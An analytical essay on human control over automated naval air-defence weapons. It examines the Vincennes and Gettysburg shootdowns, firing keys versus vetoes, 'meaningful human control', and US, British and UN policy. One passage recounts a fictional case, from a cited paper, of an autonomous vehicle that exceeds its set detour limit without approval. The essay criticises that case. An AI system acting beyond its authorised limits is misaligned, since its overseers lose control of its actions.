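The pilot of the first jet initially assumed that the missile was going after a drone. When it turned towards him, he and his weapons officer ejected. The second crew saw the explosion, then saw another missile rise from the ship and change course towards them. They used their afterburners to get away while one of them held the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind them before hitting the sea.

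An order to stop could have protected the second jet if it had come in the short interval between the first explosion and the second launch. Air Force Times puts both launches between 23:25 and 23:26. At 23:25 the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile, and somebody said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." But for almost five minutes the battle watch captain gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire.

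TWZ reports that people called for a ceasefire, but others ignored the calls or didn't hear them. Neither account describes an attempt to abort either missile in flight. The crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire on it, and the accounts don't explain why. The second jet seems to have escaped more because of its pilot and luck than because of any control aboard the ship.

A veto would have been hard to use in time for the first jet, since few people aboard had reason to doubt the identification. For the second, somebody had to connect a voice on the radio with the track the ship was about to attack and persuade the people at the weapons consoles to act, all in about a minute.

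### Would automatic rules have held fire?

The Vincennes's computers showed the airliner's correct altitude and IFF code, although the incident is usually used to argue for caution about automated weapons. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from his combat system.

A well-written doctrine statement might have saved the airliner. If it had allowed Aegis to fire only at tracks that were inbound, descending and faster than 450 knots, Flight 655 would have failed two of the three conditions, because it was climbing at about 383 knots. A computer applying that rule would have taken the altitude from the radar, unaffected by the shouting in the CIC or by the gunboats.

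The weakness of this argument is that we are writing the rule with the airliner in mind. A captain preparing for the Gulf in 1988 also had to think about attackers that looked like airliners. His orders listed a suicide attack as the most serious threat, probably from a craft that would behave normally until the last moment. Iranian military aircraft sometimes flew along commercial routes and used civilian IFF replies. Iranian F-14s also patrolled at 350 to 400 knots, almost the same speed as a climbing Airbus. Under a rule strict enough to protect Flight 655, the ship would also have held fire on some of those attackers. Under a broader rule, the system might have fired at the airliner without the delay caused by the captain's hesitation at 20 miles.

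Rules can also depend on labels that people enter. The crew had put the airliner into the system as an F-14, so a doctrine statement that used the track's identity would have operated as if the aircraft were one.

Even a simple rule may not work as described. The Vincennes had a rule meant to alert the crew to any inbound aircraft between 15 and 30 miles away. Flight 655 flew through that range, but the recordings show no alert for any aircraft. The crew may not have activated the rule, or it may have had other conditions, but Fogarty's findings don't explain why there was no alert.

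Automatic restraint would have been harder on the Gettysburg because some of the ship's own data were wrong or missing. Navy officials told reporters, including TWZ, that the IFF problem affected Aegis ships generally. A system set to fire at unidentified inbound tracks could have attacked the same jets, and perhaps the third. A minimum target speed might have protected a jet slowing to land, though with the same drawback as on Phalanx. But the second jet's burst of speed could have made it look more like a missile.

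Automatic rules would probably have helped most in 1988, when people misreported good data, and much less in 2024, when the data themselves were bad. More modestly, the computer could warn the captain when the crew reports a descent but the radar shows a climb, and leave the decision with him. That warning would have given Rogers a reason to ask one more question before turning the key. It would have done little for the Gettysburg's captain unless the computer also alerted him that IFF had failed.

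### What the Navy found and changed

Both ships had gaps in their training. The Vincennes left for the Gulf at short notice and missed two exercises designed for ships going there. In a practice attack near the Philippines, its crew had to pick out attackers from ordinary air traffic but relied mainly on Mode IV, an encrypted military reply. This was good practice for recognising friendly warplanes but not airliners, which can't send that reply. The Gettysburg had operated with its strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. According to Janes, the Navy blamed too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group.

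Crist thought that fatigue combined with stress best explained the false reports of a descent. The press accounts of the Gettysburg investigation mention stress and distraction but no finding of fatigue.

After the Vincennes incident, Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the large screens, making the IFF indicator follow the selected track automatically, and including drones that flew like airliners in missile exercises. He also wanted civilian flights to climb to 25,000 feet before crossing the Gulf. Crowe suggested displaying whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and Crist set out to correct the instruction to label every track from Iran an assumed enemy. After the Gettysburg incident, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and began 15 training initiatives. None of these measures changed the firing key. That seems right, since a stiffer key or a second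 turn would have delayed both captains but would not have given them any new information.

The investigators judged the captains by different standards. Fogarty judged Rogers on what his crew had told him, and found that he had acted reasonably. The Pentagon faulted Rogers's air-warfare adviser, Commander Lustig, for not adequately verifying the information he passed on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. But the Secretary of Defense's memorandum in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) records that he told Crist to withdraw an administrative censure.

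The Gettysburg investigators judged the ship's captain by all the information available to him, including what he could have learned about his faulty equipment. They called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent", and the Navy relieved him of command the following month. By that standard, Rogers would have borne more blame, because a display in the same room showed the correct altitude.

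## Do these switches amount to meaningful human control?

Captain Rogers himself turned the firing key that destroyed Flight 655, after holding his fire for ten miles. A rule that required only that a human authorise each shot would have allowed the shot. "Meaningful human control" requires more than that, but people disagree about how much more.

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 paper on UK government policy by Article 36, a British campaign group. The group left the meaning open to give governments something to negotiate about. In 2016 Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, writing for Article 36, set a minimum. A machine shouldn't apply force without any human control, and a person who presses "fire" because a computer suggests it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", isn't really in control. The anthropologist Lucy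 Suchman sets a much higher standard, requiring people to deliberate about the target before every attack. Phalanx in automatic and Aegis in Auto-Special both fail her standard, but either might meet Roff and Moyes's minimum, depending on what the crew understood when it switched the system on.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. They derived two conditions for meaningful human control from this theory.

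The first, tracking, requires the whole system, people included, to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. One way to test this is to ask whether the weapon would behave differently if a fact that ought to matter changed. For example, the gun should hold fire if the target were a friendly helicopter instead of a missile.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designed or uses the system must understand what it can do, or be in a position to understand it, and must also recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

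Neither condition mentions a switch. A captain could meet both from a cabin, hours before the shot, and a sailor with a finger on the button could fail both. Here is how four arrangements from earlier sections do:

| Arrangement | Does it respond to the relevant reasons? | Does someone who understands it answer for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dead-man key, one target in view | Yes, as far as the operator can see and react | Yes, the operator |
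| Latched key, automatic rules active | Only as far as the rules describe the threat | The captain, if the captain knows how the rules combine |
| Veto over a close-in gun | Mostly to movement, unless someone who knows better steps in | Whoever put the gun in automatic, and seldom the person at the veto |
| Key turned on another person's report | Only if the report is true | Depends on what each of them understood |

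A sailor who holds a gun's firing key closed while watching one boat through a sight can let go if the boat's crew raise their hands. The gun then stops, though any shell already fired keeps going. This is about as good as human control gets, in large part because the sailor can see the target. The Saratoga's firing operator also had his hands on the controls, but he didn't know which ships he was aiming at.

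With a latched key and active doctrine statements, the ship responds to speed, height, course and IFF replies, which stand in for the captain's real reason for firing. If a friendly jet with failed IFF took the missile's place on the same course, the ship would still fire unless someone intervened. The system may meet the tracing condition better than the tracking condition, because a captain who has read, tested and approved the rules knows what they do and expects to answer for them. However, Montgomery's interviews suggest that people may understand each statement but not the combination, which would weaken the case for tracing.

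Phalanx tests only how an object moves, which is a cruder stand-in for the reasons people have to fire or hold fire. The veto makes the gun responsive to other reasons only if the operator has information the gun lacks and time to act on it. When the Jarrett's gun fired at the Missouri's chaff, the decision that mattered was to leave the gun free to fire, so it would be odd to trace those rounds to whoever failed to stop them within a second or two.

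The Vincennes case is harder to judge. The ship's weapons did what Captain Rogers wanted, so in a narrow sense they tracked his reasons. But he was acting on the false belief that the aircraft was descending. If the system includes the crew and its displays, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend, it failed to respond to the fact that mattered most, even though a person made the decision. Tracing is less of a problem, because Rogers understood his ship and knew he would have to answer for the shot.

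The computer may have contributed to that false report even though its data were correct. Bode and Watts point out that Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number and then given the old number to a US Navy A-6 landing on a carrier. Rogers didn't know about the change, and anyone who asked for the altitude of the old track would have got that of the descending A-6.

Tracing also fails on the Saratoga, because no one had all the necessary understanding. The firing operator understood the launcher but not the situation. The TAO understood the situation but didn't know what "arm and tune" would make the sailors do.

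Whether a weapon has a firing key doesn't settle whether human control over it is meaningful. A well-tested automatic firing rule used in an empty stretch of sea can meet both conditions better than a key turned by someone with bad information.

### Has practice lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts argue that navies and armies have been weakening human control for decades without anyone openly deciding to. They call that control "meaningless" both because operators can't properly deliberate at the speed of these weapons and because the operator's role has shrunk as machines have taken over more tasks.

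Their first piece of evidence is a catalogue of 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have used. It contains 11 close-in weapons, 11 longer-range systems and six designed against ballistic missiles, and includes Phalanx, Goalkeeper, Sea Wolf and Aegis. For each system, they looked for upgrades that automated more tasks. As rough measures of automation, they also recorded how soon the system can engage a target after detecting it and how many targets it can handle at once. Several of the close-in weapons can reportedly engage within about six seconds of detection.

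The weapon's reaction time is six seconds. A crew that has been watching the aircraft may have had much longer to assess it, but six seconds is far too little for anyone seeing it for the first time.

The second piece of evidence is a set of five failures. One is Flight 655, and two are cases in which American Patriot missiles hit friendly aircraft in 2003. The others are airliners shot down by land-based Russian-made missiles:

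- Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, over eastern Ukraine in 2014, with 298 people aboard. The launch vehicle seems to have been operating alone, without the separate radar and command vehicles that normally help its crew to work out what they are looking at. Bode and Watts acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the engagement was automatic.
- Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, near Tehran in 2020, with 176 people aboard. According to an Iranian commander, the air defence network had told the crew that cruise missiles were coming. The operator tried to get authorisation but couldn't get through, had about ten seconds to interpret the radar, and fired.

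The Iranian case closely resembles turning a firing key based on another person's report. The operator had a choice and even tried to consult someone, but had already been told what the next object on the screen would be.

Bode and Watts conclude from these cases that an operator needs three things: to understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, to understand the situation, and to be able to question the machine's choice instead of trusting it too much. They add, almost in passing, that the operator should also be able to abort, which is the only one of the four that a veto switch provides.

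The list is sensible, but the evidence for a general decline is weaker. All five cases are failures. Bode and Watts contrast the Vincennes with the frigate Sides, which lacked Aegis and whose captain had the same radar data but held fire. But one contrast can't show how often human control fails or whether automation makes it worse. Flight 655 also fits their argument poorly because, according to the official inquiry, Rogers might have held fire if he had relied only on his combat system. Bode and Watts also describe a decision made within four minutes of the airliner's appearance, but those four minutes ended when the ship announced that it intended to fire. Rogers then waited about three more minutes before firing.

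They also claim that people have come to regard the operator's reduced role as normal. They call this an emerging norm, meaning a shared but unwritten sense of what is appropriate. Their best evidence comes from a group on their own side, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2020 it wrote that Phalanx and the Israeli Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". If even the campaigners accept these weapons, the standard for meaningful control may well have shifted to fit what navies already had.

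A more charitable reading is that the Campaign considered the matter and concluded that a gun for shooting down missiles is less worrying than a weapon that targets people. It argued that these systems work within tight limits, in fairly controlled surroundings, against munitions rather than people, and that a human can override them. The last reason is the weakest, because an override is of little use if the operator has no time to use it.

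Two years after his report with Bode, Watts put the argument more cautiously in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to a British parliamentary inquiry. He wrote that operators had "on certain occasions" appeared to lose track of the situation, and acknowledged that open sources generally can't establish the operator's part in authorising a strike. That also limits the catalogue, which relies on manufacturers' brochures, ministry factsheets, think-tank reports and the press. A brochure may advertise an automatic mode that crews rarely use. Watts wants governments to publish more about what operators do, and suggests following the model of a briefing the United States gave at the UN on its land-based defences against rockets and mortars. For warships, the public record often omits which setting was in use, even in well-known engagements.

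### Control before the shot

The opposing view is that people exercise control before the weapon fires rather than at the moment of firing, by deciding what kind of target it may attack, where it may operate and for how long. Bode and Watts discuss two reports on human control, one by the Campaign and the other by a Swedish research institute and the Red Cross. Both count such limits as part of meaningful control, alongside the operator's role, but neither ranks them.

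An example shows how much these limits can achieve. Suppose four missiles attack a ship in an hour, and its gun will fire at them and at any friendly aircraft flying low and fast towards it. Far out at sea, with no friendly base or carrier nearby, the chance of such an aircraft appearing in that hour might be 1 in 1,000, so almost everything the gun fires at will be a missile. Next to a carrier with four jets coming back to land, half of its targets will be friendly. The gun and its rules are the same in both places, so it is the captain's choice to use the gun far out at sea that makes a crude rule track the right reasons.

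This is real control, and it doesn't require fast reflexes. But it lasts only as long as the circumstances do. If a helicopter from another ship turns up, someone has to notice and change the setting, which again depends on having enough time and attention. Bode and Watts therefore insist that limits on place and target type can't make up for a poor relationship between operator and machine. They are right when circumstances change during an engagement, but their view seems too strict for an hour in which nothing else could have been in the air.

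In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher Kate Devitt turns the idea of early decisions into a procedure modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. A commander would similarly write an "advance control directive" for situations in which events move too fast for people, or so slowly that nobody could keep paying attention. Before signing, the commander would work with the system in simulations that run at human speed, slowing down a missile defence so that the commander could examine each choice and speeding up a long, dull patrol.

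Devitt requires that the commander be free of coercion, have the relevant facts and be able to reason about hypothetical situations and probabilities. Someone who signs after seeing only the information that suits another person's agenda hasn't properly decided anything. She also wants directives to cover what the system will not do, because commanders are responsible for omissions as well as actions.

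She acknowledges a problem with the medical comparison. There is plenty of evidence that care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop unpredictably and patients can't foresee the choices their doctors will face. She replies that a machine is easier to limit than an illness and can't change its mind about the agreement. That helps, but in the Gulf the unexpected events were in the machine's surroundings: a late airliner, a gunfight and a jammed gun. Patients also accept risks to their own bodies, whereas the passengers on an airliner haven't agreed to any risk from the weapon.

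Adam Hepworth and colleagues use the phrase differently in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026). They start from mission command, in which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them work out how. A machine could be one of those subordinates, acting on the commander's stated intention within set limits. They argue that direct control wastes the speed of autonomous systems and depends on radio links that an enemy will jam.

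Their example is a fictional battle in which an unmanned vehicle, not a weapon, carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 or 3% and is within its limits. Then a fallen tree forces a 7% detour. The vehicle sends a message that doesn't get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves it afterwards.

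When this vehicle loses its signal, it gains freedom, which is reasonable for an ambulance but would be alarming for a gun. A dead-man control works the other way, removing a weapon's permission to fire when the signal is lost. Hepworth and colleagues even call the vehicle's response a "failsafe-mode action", almost the reverse of what the term means for a firing circuit. A naval version would need to distinguish limits that the machine may stretch to complete its mission from limits on the use of force, which it may not stretch. Mission command sets both kinds of limits for human officers, but the story includes no test of the limits on force.

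The argument also relies heavily on the story. An earlier analyst had given a mixed verdict on whether machines could follow a commander's intent, take orders or show disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all three answers to "yes", partly because the vehicle in their story does all three. A story can make an idea clear, but it can't show that a real vehicle would behave as well as one they invented.

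Devitt's proposal is the closer of the two to what Aegis crews already do. A doctrine statement is a short directive with testable conditions, and the ship can't reinterpret it. Her procedure would mainly add more rehearsal and a record of what the captain knew when approving the statement, and these additions alone would make it worth having.

### When a trained program identifies the target

The discussion so far has assumed that the software follows rules people can read. A learned classifier is a program that developers train on labelled examples instead of writing out its conditions. Given a radar return or camera image, it might output "anti-ship missile" with a score of 97%.

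In 2021 Bode and Watts treated machine learning in air defence as a possibility for future systems. By 2025, according to Watermolen, it was helping Aegis filter noise from radar data. Filtering is a more limited task than identification, but if a filter wrongly discards an echo, the operator has no chance to notice it.

When a classifier selects the target, releasing a dead-man key still opens the firing contact and a veto still stops the gun, but it is harder for the operator to know when to use them. If a written rule selects a track, an operator who doubts it can compare the track's speed and height with the rule's conditions. A classifier's score gives the operator nothing similar to check. Suppose its developers trained it on images in which most drones happened to appear against haze and most aircraft against clear sky. It might learn to recognise haze instead of drones. It would still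 do well in tests on images from the same collection, but it could mistake a friendly helicopter in haze for a drone.

Hepworth and colleagues give a milder example of the same problem. A supply vehicle keeps following one sergeant because a quirk in its training makes it favour familiar data, but the soldiers start to think it is fond of him. A sailor who has seen a classifier get everything right for a month could just as easily credit it with good judgement.

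Tracking becomes hard to establish because nobody can list what the classifier responds to. Tracing also becomes harder, because the developers know how they trained the classifier and the captain knows the waters the ship will enter, but neither has both kinds of knowledge.

Neither version of human command solves the problem of unpredictable machine behaviour. Hepworth and colleagues rely on designed limits, certification, joint training and outputs that a commander can inspect, rather than trying to predict everything the machine will do, which they say may be impossible. They describe shared understanding between people and machines as an open research problem. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to satisfy law and ethics. This is a serious gap in her proposal, since a captain can't give informed approval in advance to behaviour that nobody can foresee.

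However, an operator who doesn't understand a classifier can still catch its mistakes if there is another way to check its answers. The maker of Crotale, a French short-range missile system, claims that its infrared camera lets the operator tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, which a radar screen can't do. The maker has an interest in promoting its camera, but the principle is sound. Visual checks fail when the target is too far away to see or arrives too quickly. Even in good conditions they aren't a complete safeguard, since some of the West Point cadets accepted an algorithm's wrong answer despite having a recognition guide to hand.

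Designers could also limit what the classifier is allowed to decide. Suppose a written rule selects the targets, and the classifier can only block a shot, which it does when it reports a friendly or civilian aircraft. In an invented example, under the rule alone the ship would fire at 20 such aircraft. If the classifier recognises 90% of them, the ship would fire at two. If it also mistakes 3% of missiles for aircraft, three missiles in every 100 would get through. The captain would have to decide whether the added protection for aircraft justifies that risk to the ship. But a classifier error could no longer make the ship fire at something the rule excludes, and the captain can still read the rule.

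Using the classifier to add targets that no written rule covers would be much harder to justify, because the ship would fire for reasons that nobody aboard could state.

### Who answers for the shot?

Devitt lists three usual conditions for moral responsibility: a person must be free to decide, know the circumstances and be able to act. Holding a switch doesn't guarantee any of them. The Saratoga's firing operator didn't know the circumstances, and a sailor with one second to use a veto may know them but be unable to act in time.

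Such a person can still become the scapegoat that van Diggelen and colleagues warned about. Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car designed to crush in a collision. Devitt's own term is a "cooked apple". Unlike a bad apple, who knowingly does wrong, a cooked apple is a competent, well-meaning person whose role in the system has become too small to allow a real decision.

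Bode and Watts suspect that officials readily blame "human error" after an airliner is shot down because it is easier to fault one operator than to ask whether the job was possible. After Flight 752, an Iranian general said that any mistake "was made by one of our members". That may be true, but it doesn't explain much, because the operator had ten seconds to decide, had received a false warning and had no contact with superiors.

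Hepworth and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons leave no gap in responsibility, because a chain of responsible people always designed, approved and deployed the system. They are right that a navy can't simply blame a missile launcher. But having authority over a system doesn't guarantee understanding it. On the Saratoga, every order came from somebody entitled to give it, and the ship still fired two missiles that no officer wanted to launch. Tracing requires at least one person who understood what the system would do, and even a long chain may not contain one. With a learned classifier, the people who collected the examples, tested the program, approved it and switched it on might each have sensibly relied on someone else.

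The phrase "in a position to understand" prevents ignorance from becoming a convenient defence. The person in charge should answer for not having information they could have obtained, but if the design hides it, more of the responsibility belongs to the designers and to whoever accepted their work. The Gettysburg's investigators applied much the same standard when they judged the captain partly on what he could have learned about his faulty equipment. The Saratoga's Court of Inquiry took a similar approach when it found that the firing operator had made no error.

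How a navy assigns blame also affects whether people use the veto. Devitt warns that operators who are used to being outpaced by a machine may avoid stepping in, even when things seem to be going badly, so that nobody can blame them. A sailor who stops a shot at a real missile has clearly caused the damage that follows, while one who lets the computer fire at a friendly jet can say it was the computer's decision. A navy that wants sailors to use the veto has to protect those who use it honestly and turn out to be wrong.

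The same goes for the officers who choose the gun's mode. They can avoid shooting down a friendly aircraft by keeping the gun in stand-by, but that puts their own crew at risk. The attack on the Stark ended the careers of two officers, although their ship's gun never fired.

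## What do governments require of human control over naval weapons?

The United States, Britain and most states in the UN talks agree that people must keep some control over weapons that choose their own targets. But their rules and drafts don't require a firing key for every shot, and they leave navies considerable freedom to use Phalanx and Aegis in automatic mode.

### The American directive

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

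Neither edition explains what levels of human judgment are appropriate, as the Arms Control Association pointed out. American diplomats told the UN talks in 2018 that "appropriate" was a flexible term because no single level suits every weapon. They added that people can exercise judgment without manual control, by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A captain who activates a doctrine statement before an attack exercises judgment in this sense, even if nobody approves each shot.

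The directive's definitions, some of which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes, are more precise:

| Kind of weapon | Who selects the target | Naval example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who selects a target or a specific group of targets | A homing missile fired at a track the crew has chosen |
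| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, but operators can override it | Phalanx in automatic, or Aegis in Auto-Special |
| Other autonomous | The weapon, without a supervising operator | None of the ship defences described so far |

A semi-autonomous weapon needs something like a firing key, because it isn't supposed to attack until a person has chosen the target, while an operator-supervised weapon needs only a way for a person to veto an attack.

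A Pentagon directive normally requires senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship against time-critical or saturation attacks, but only for local defence and only when they target equipment, not people. Exempt weapons must still be tested and meet the requirement for human judgment.

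Phalanx easily fits this exemption when it fires at a missile. Auto-Special fits less clearly, because a destroyer protecting a carrier 20 km away may not count as local defence, and a fighter aircraft, though equipment, has a person inside.

The directive also requires that trained operators readily understand which actions they have to take and which the system will take. The controls must give clear feedback on the system's status, and operators need clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. Clear feedback could have shown the Saratoga's TAO that sailors had armed a launcher with live missiles, or warned the Gettysburg's crew that IFF wasn't working.

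The directive requires clear procedures for deactivating a weapon, but it sets no time limit and doesn't distinguish between stopping one engagement and disabling every weapon, so these procedures may not provide a useful veto.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or get an operator's input before continuing. This protects against a weapon that keeps searching for targets after the reason for using it has gone. It wouldn't have protected Flight 655, because the Vincennes shot the airliner down within the time and area the ship's captain intended.

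### American policy in 2026

The Pentagon's plans for choosing targets are moving from keys towards vetoes. In April 2026 it approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, which it hasn't published but Bloomberg News has reviewed. According to Bloomberg's report, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes current practice as a human in the loop initiating actions. It envisions a future in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

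Close-in ship defences have been able to select and fire on targets automatically for decades. But a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. That is hard to reconcile with Phalanx in automatic mode unless "AI" excludes older software that follows written rules, or the critical decision is the one to switch on automatic fire. Either reading is possible, but the directive doesn't require a human in the loop for every shot.

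The targeting doctrine doesn't replace the directive. In early June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* (Formosa Deportiva), a Spanish version of the same report. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) describes the memorandum as an order to speed up the use of AI while keeping it reliable, steerable and controllable. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a public announcement of a new directive, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force.

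Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need only an update. For navies, the exemption for ship defence may matter more than the definitions, because it determines which new weapons can skip senior review. If a new directive extended the exemption from local defence to the defence of a whole fleet, navies could field longer-range automatic weapons with much less scrutiny.

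### Britain's policy and the Phalanx answer

The British Ministry of Defence's June 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising the weapon as it operates or by setting limits beforehand.

A Royal Navy captain could therefore satisfy the policy with a firing key, a veto or a decision about when and where Phalanx may fire by itself. That flexibility is sensible because the gun's risks depend heavily on what else is nearby. It also makes the policy hard to break, since somebody sets limits for almost any use of Phalanx.

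The important questions are therefore who may choose automatic fire and under what conditions. In March 2026 the British government declined to disclose which directive authorises fully automatic fire from Phalanx. It has good reason to keep the directive's contents secret, because an attacker could benefit from knowing when the gun must wait for approval, but the directive's name would reveal much less. Without the name, people outside the government can't easily check whether the rules for Phalanx follow the published policy.

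### What the UN text would cover

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as blinding lasers. Its group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent three years drafting elements for a possible agreement.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of 18 December 2025) covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if its target's parameters are set beforehand or if it is used only to destroy objects. Phalanx in automatic mode and Aegis in Auto-Special mode both fit this description, even when they fire only at missiles.

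The experts considered treating some weapons differently because of their purpose. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair told them on 4 September 2026 that the description depended on what a system could do, not on its primary function or the purpose of its design, and that the group had not adopted proposals based on either. A gun built to defend a ship therefore gets no exemption for being defensive, and the description seems to cover Phalanx even while its crew keeps it in manual mode.

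The chair also distinguished between a group of targets that people have chosen and a category of targets that the weapon searches for itself. An officer who designates a particular formation of four attack boats has chosen the targets. But if a doctrine statement covers any fast inbound track below a certain height, the system determines which objects qualify, so the weapon still fits the description.

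That description doesn't ban anything by itself. The December draft would prohibit autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of war, including those whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as that law requires. For the rest, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to provide it. Several of these correspond to choices that crews already make:

- Limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. Doctrine statements can restrict targets and areas, while turning the Fire Inhibit Switch (FIS) back to red ends the period of automatic fire.
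- Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without a person's involvement. This would rule out a classifier that widened its idea of a hostile target by learning during a battle.
- Make timely deactivation possible, "and/or" build in a way for the weapon to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- Review changes that significantly affect how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. A software update to a deployed Aegis ship could qualify.

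A limit on the number of engagements is the most unusual of these for a warship. Suppose a captain allows eight automatic engagements before the crew must renew permission. If the system mistakes returning jets for missiles, it can fire at no more than eight of them, even if nobody notices the error. But if ten missiles attack, the ship may have to wait for permission while two are still approaching. The best limit therefore depends on how many missiles the captain expects and how quickly the crew can renew permission.

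The "and/or" weakens the draft's requirement for a veto. A weapon that deactivates itself after ten minutes would meet the requirement even if no operator could stop it during those ten minutes. The draft also says that states "should" take these measures, whereas it calls weapons that can't comply with the law "prohibited".

### From the September report to the November conference

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on Friday 4 September, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting held the following week. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) records that it was already Saturday when they finished. The chair had earlier proposed that they "stop the clock".

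The adopted text differs from the December draft. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch called the result "significantly watered down". The chair said the adopted version still required control and human judgment, and included measures for providing them. The detailed list in the December draft is better evidence of what states were discussing than of what they accepted.

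Turkey put its interpretation on record before the group adopted the report. It said the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard and didn't require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the text to permit autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits that a person had authorised earlier. On that reading, a ship could keep Auto-Special, and its crew wouldn't need a key or a veto at the moment of firing.

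The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. States gave the expert group two years to develop an international instrument and recommend its legal nature, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They didn't agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

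The CCW works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. More than 100 states wanted a treaty, but Russia obstructed tighter limits and the United States opposed binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026), which cites The Guardian. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The experts' text currently imposes no new legal duty on warships.

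### How the camps would treat ship defences

The states and organisations that want a treaty do not necessarily want to remove guns like Phalanx. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. Before the September meeting, the ICRC (2026) proposed restricting other autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature". Since 2021 it has also called for human supervision and timely deactivation, which together amount to a veto.

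Under the Red Cross rule, Phalanx could still fire automatically at an anti-ship missile, because the missile is military by nature. A fishing boat packed with explosives is civilian by nature, though it may become a lawful target because of how the attackers use it. A person would therefore have to select the boat as a target, even if the gun could recognise an attack from the boat's speed and course. Requiring a firing key here seems reasonable, because the ship's crew usually has more time to respond to a boat than to a missile, and firing on a boat by mistake is likely to kill the people aboard it.

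Austria wants states to negotiate a line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons, and argues that without one, each country will interpret the law differently. Russia responds that existing law already applies and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Under Russia's approach, a navy could require a firing key, provide only a veto, or rely on rules written months earlier, and other states would have no agreed standard on which to base an objection.

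Britain and China both welcomed the September report and called for a new mandate that states could broadly accept, but neither country's statement specified what a ship's controls should do. The United States opposes binding international rules, though it has a fairly detailed national directive. The directive sets requirements for American designers, but other countries' navies have no duty to follow it.

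The rules and proposals compare as follows. "Neither" means a navy could comply without giving an operator a key or a veto over individual shots.

| Rule or proposal | What it calls for | How a navy could comply |
|---|---|---|
| US, human judgment in general | Neither | Decide in advance how, when, where and why to use the weapon |
| US, procedures to activate and deactivate | Either | Provide a control that permits fire or one that stops it |
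| US, semi-autonomous weapons | A key, in effect | Have an operator select the target |
| US, operator-supervised weapons | A veto | Let an operator override the weapon |
| Britain, 2022 | Neither | Supervise the weapon or set its limits beforehand |
| UN experts' draft, December 2025 | Neither | Limit the operation and let the weapon deactivate itself |
| Red Cross proposals | A veto | Limit the targets and let a person intervene in time |

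The table measures the wording of the rules, not how safe the weapons are.

### Permission by radio

An armed vessel with nobody aboard needs a radio link between the operator's control and the weapon. In 2021 the American test vessel Ranger fired an SM-6, a long-range missile that Aegis ships also carry. US Navy plans for a large uncrewed surface vessel have allowed for operators to be either in the loop, controlling the vessel remotely, or on the loop, while the vessel operates more autonomously.

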